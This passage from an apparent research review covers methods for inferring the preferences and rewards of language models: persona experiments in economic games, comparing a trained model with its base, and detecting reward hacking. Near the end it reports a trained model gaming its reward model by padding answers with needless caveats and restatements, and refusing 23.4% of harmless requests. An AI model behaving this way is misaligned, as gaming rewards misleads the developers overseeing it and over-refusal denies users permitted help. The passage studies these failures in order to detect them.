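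| Cares only about tokens (w₁) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Gives tokens half the weight (w₁) | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Gives tokens a third of the weight (w₁) | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Likes inequality, half the weight (w₂) | −0.50 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Cares only about the environment (w₃) | 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

The games hardly distinguish a material weight of one third from one half. The environmental persona's average of 0.76 also covers a wide range: 0.99 in the collective-risk game, 0.88 in the public goods game and only 0.42 in the common-pool game, possibly because harvesting less from a common pool can both protect the stock and raise the agent's own earnings, which makes the two motives harder to tell apart from its choices.

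In the one-shot tests without a persona, all three models valued their partner's tokens about as much as their own and put a high weight on the environment. In the games, again without a persona, their estimated altruism was close to zero and their environmental weight was lower.

To check that this wasn't a failure of planning, Abels and colleagues used the weights from the tests to predict choices in the final round, when there is nothing left to plan for. The language models still earned more for themselves than predicted. But κ still affects choices in the final round of a longer game, and the model fitted to one-shot tests has no κ, so some of the gap could come from repeating earlier, less generous choices. Using only one-round games would remove this possibility. Repetition is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since something else must have made the earlier choices less generous.

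### Is the instruction the true reward?

For extreme personas, the persona roughly provides what was missing for the mice, a known reward function to check the estimates against. An agent told to care only about the environment should have w₃ = 1 if it follows the instruction, whatever scale the analyst uses.

The intermediate targets are much less secure, because the researchers chose numbers to represent instructions written in words. One persona cares about both players' tokens but places "particularly strong importance" on equality and the environment. Its target is a third for each of the three weights, although a reader could reasonably take the words to mean that tokens count for less. The instructions also don't specify how many tokens an environmental unit is worth. If the estimate is 0.47 and the target is 0.33, the error could come from the wording, the language model's response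 to it, or the estimation. Each persona had only one wording, so the experiment can't separate these sources of error.

Abels and colleagues show that the fitted weights' departures from their targets are partly systematic. They held the weights at their targets, refitted the behavioural parameters and predicted choices in new scenarios. Letting the weights vary as well improved the predictions in every game, on all six measures. The systematic part needn't be a preference, because a stable bias towards the number 5, for example, would also carry over to new scenarios.

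The same caution applies to predictions across games. Parameters fitted in one game usually predicted the exact choice in another at least as well as a nearly perfect planner with the intended weights did. But the researchers carried over κ and the other behavioural parameters along with the weights, so stable habits could have contributed to this success.

A firmer check would be to simulate agents with known weights and a known κ in the same 500 scenarios, then fit the model to their choices. This would show which weights the model can recover and how often it confuses the two kinds of parameter. Abels and colleagues report no such test. In bandit tasks, similar simulations showed that a standard model could find a learning bias where there was none.

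The persona that cares about nothing could also help estimate a model's default policy, which analysts of people and animals have had to guess. The researchers leave this persona out of comparisons with a target, but if a model follows the instruction to care about nothing, its choices show what it does when no outcome matters to it.

### Comparing a model with its base

For some language models, the default is available directly. Developers often turn a model into an assistant by training it to score well on a *reward model*, a separate network that rates answers. A penalty on the KL divergence stops the trained model from moving too far from the base model it started as. If the training finds the best trade-off, the trained model π follows the default-policy formula from the simulated agent, with the base model as the default d and 1/λ as the strength of the penalty. The reward for answer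 y to prompt x is then

R(x,y) = (1/λ) log( π(y|x) / d(y|x) ) + (1/λ) log Z(x)

Suppose the base model and the trained model both restate the question in 90% of their answers. The log ratio of their probabilities is then the same for restating as for not restating, so the analyst doesn't mistake this inherited habit for something the training rewarded. With the wrong base model, one that restated the question only half the time, the log ratio would be higher for restating than for not restating by ln 9, or about 2.2.

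The last term, log Z(x), depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so the log ratio leaves it unknown. Rawat illustrates this with a simplified engine-replacement problem, in which mileage corresponds to the prompt. The true reward for keeping an engine is 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, and the reward for replacing it is −0.5 at both. The log ratios for keeping and replacing are 0.24 and −1.26 at low mileage, and 0.30 and −0.40 at high mileage. The differences between the two actions, 1.5 and 0.7, are correct, but the log ratios wrongly make keeping an engine look slightly better at high mileage than at low mileage. Similarly, for a language model, the log ratio can rank two answers to one question but can't compare answers to different questions.

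Beigi and colleagues developed a way to learn this reward from sampled answers without computing their probabilities. For each prompt, they take one answer from the trained model and four from the base model, shuffle them, and train a network to pick out the trained model's answer by scoring each one. Suppose there are just two candidates. One is three times as likely under the trained model as under the base, and the other is half as likely. By Bayes' rule, the first came from the trained model with probability 3/(3 + 0.5), or 86%. To match this probability, the network must score the first answer ln 6 higher than the second, which is the difference between their log ratios. Z(x) cancels because both answers have the same prompt.

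Beigi and colleagues tested the method on versions of Llama-2-7B trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although they claim in the paper's introduction that it was at least 0.89 in every case. The recovered and true rewards ranked pairs of answers the same way 84–88% of the time. The researchers also trained new models on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers to those of the original trained models 46–49% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they were equally good.

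These tests favour the method because the researchers trained the models with the same kind of penalty that the formula assumes. The formula can also produce a reward for a model trained another way, such as by copying transcripts, but that reward would only describe how the model had changed. The reward's scale is also uncertain, because the paper's derivation drops the strength of the penalty, which an outside analyst may not know.

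*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) also compares a trained model with its base, but uses a Bayesian method to estimate a range of plausible rewards instead of one. It uses the width of this range to measure how far the reward remains unidentified. However, some of the width comes from having a limited number of answers, so only the part that would remain with unlimited data shows that the reward can't be identified.

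Even a perfectly recovered reward may not be what anyone wanted the model to pursue. In *reward hacking*, a model learns to exploit flaws in the reward model, for instance by padding its answers because longer ones score better. Beigi and colleagues split the recovered reward into features and looked for ones that were unusually active in answers that showed hacking. For a reward model that favoured length, they found 22, including needless caveats and restatements of the same point. In another case, the trained model refused 23.4% of harmless requests, and penalising the suspect features reduced this to 8.2%. To find the features, though, they needed a set of answers that people had already labelled as hacking, typically 100 to 500, because the model's choices showed what training had reinforced but not which parts of it were mistakes.

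Knowing the base model also doesn't reveal why a habit grew during training. Suppose that in a game with two options, the base model repeats its last move 80% of the time and the trained model 95%. Subtracting the base model's log odds of repeating from the trained model's leaves 1.56. The reward model may have favoured consistency, or training for something else may have strengthened the habit by accident. Comparing the two language models' choices would not distinguish these explanations, but scoring consistent and inconsistent answers with the reward model would help.
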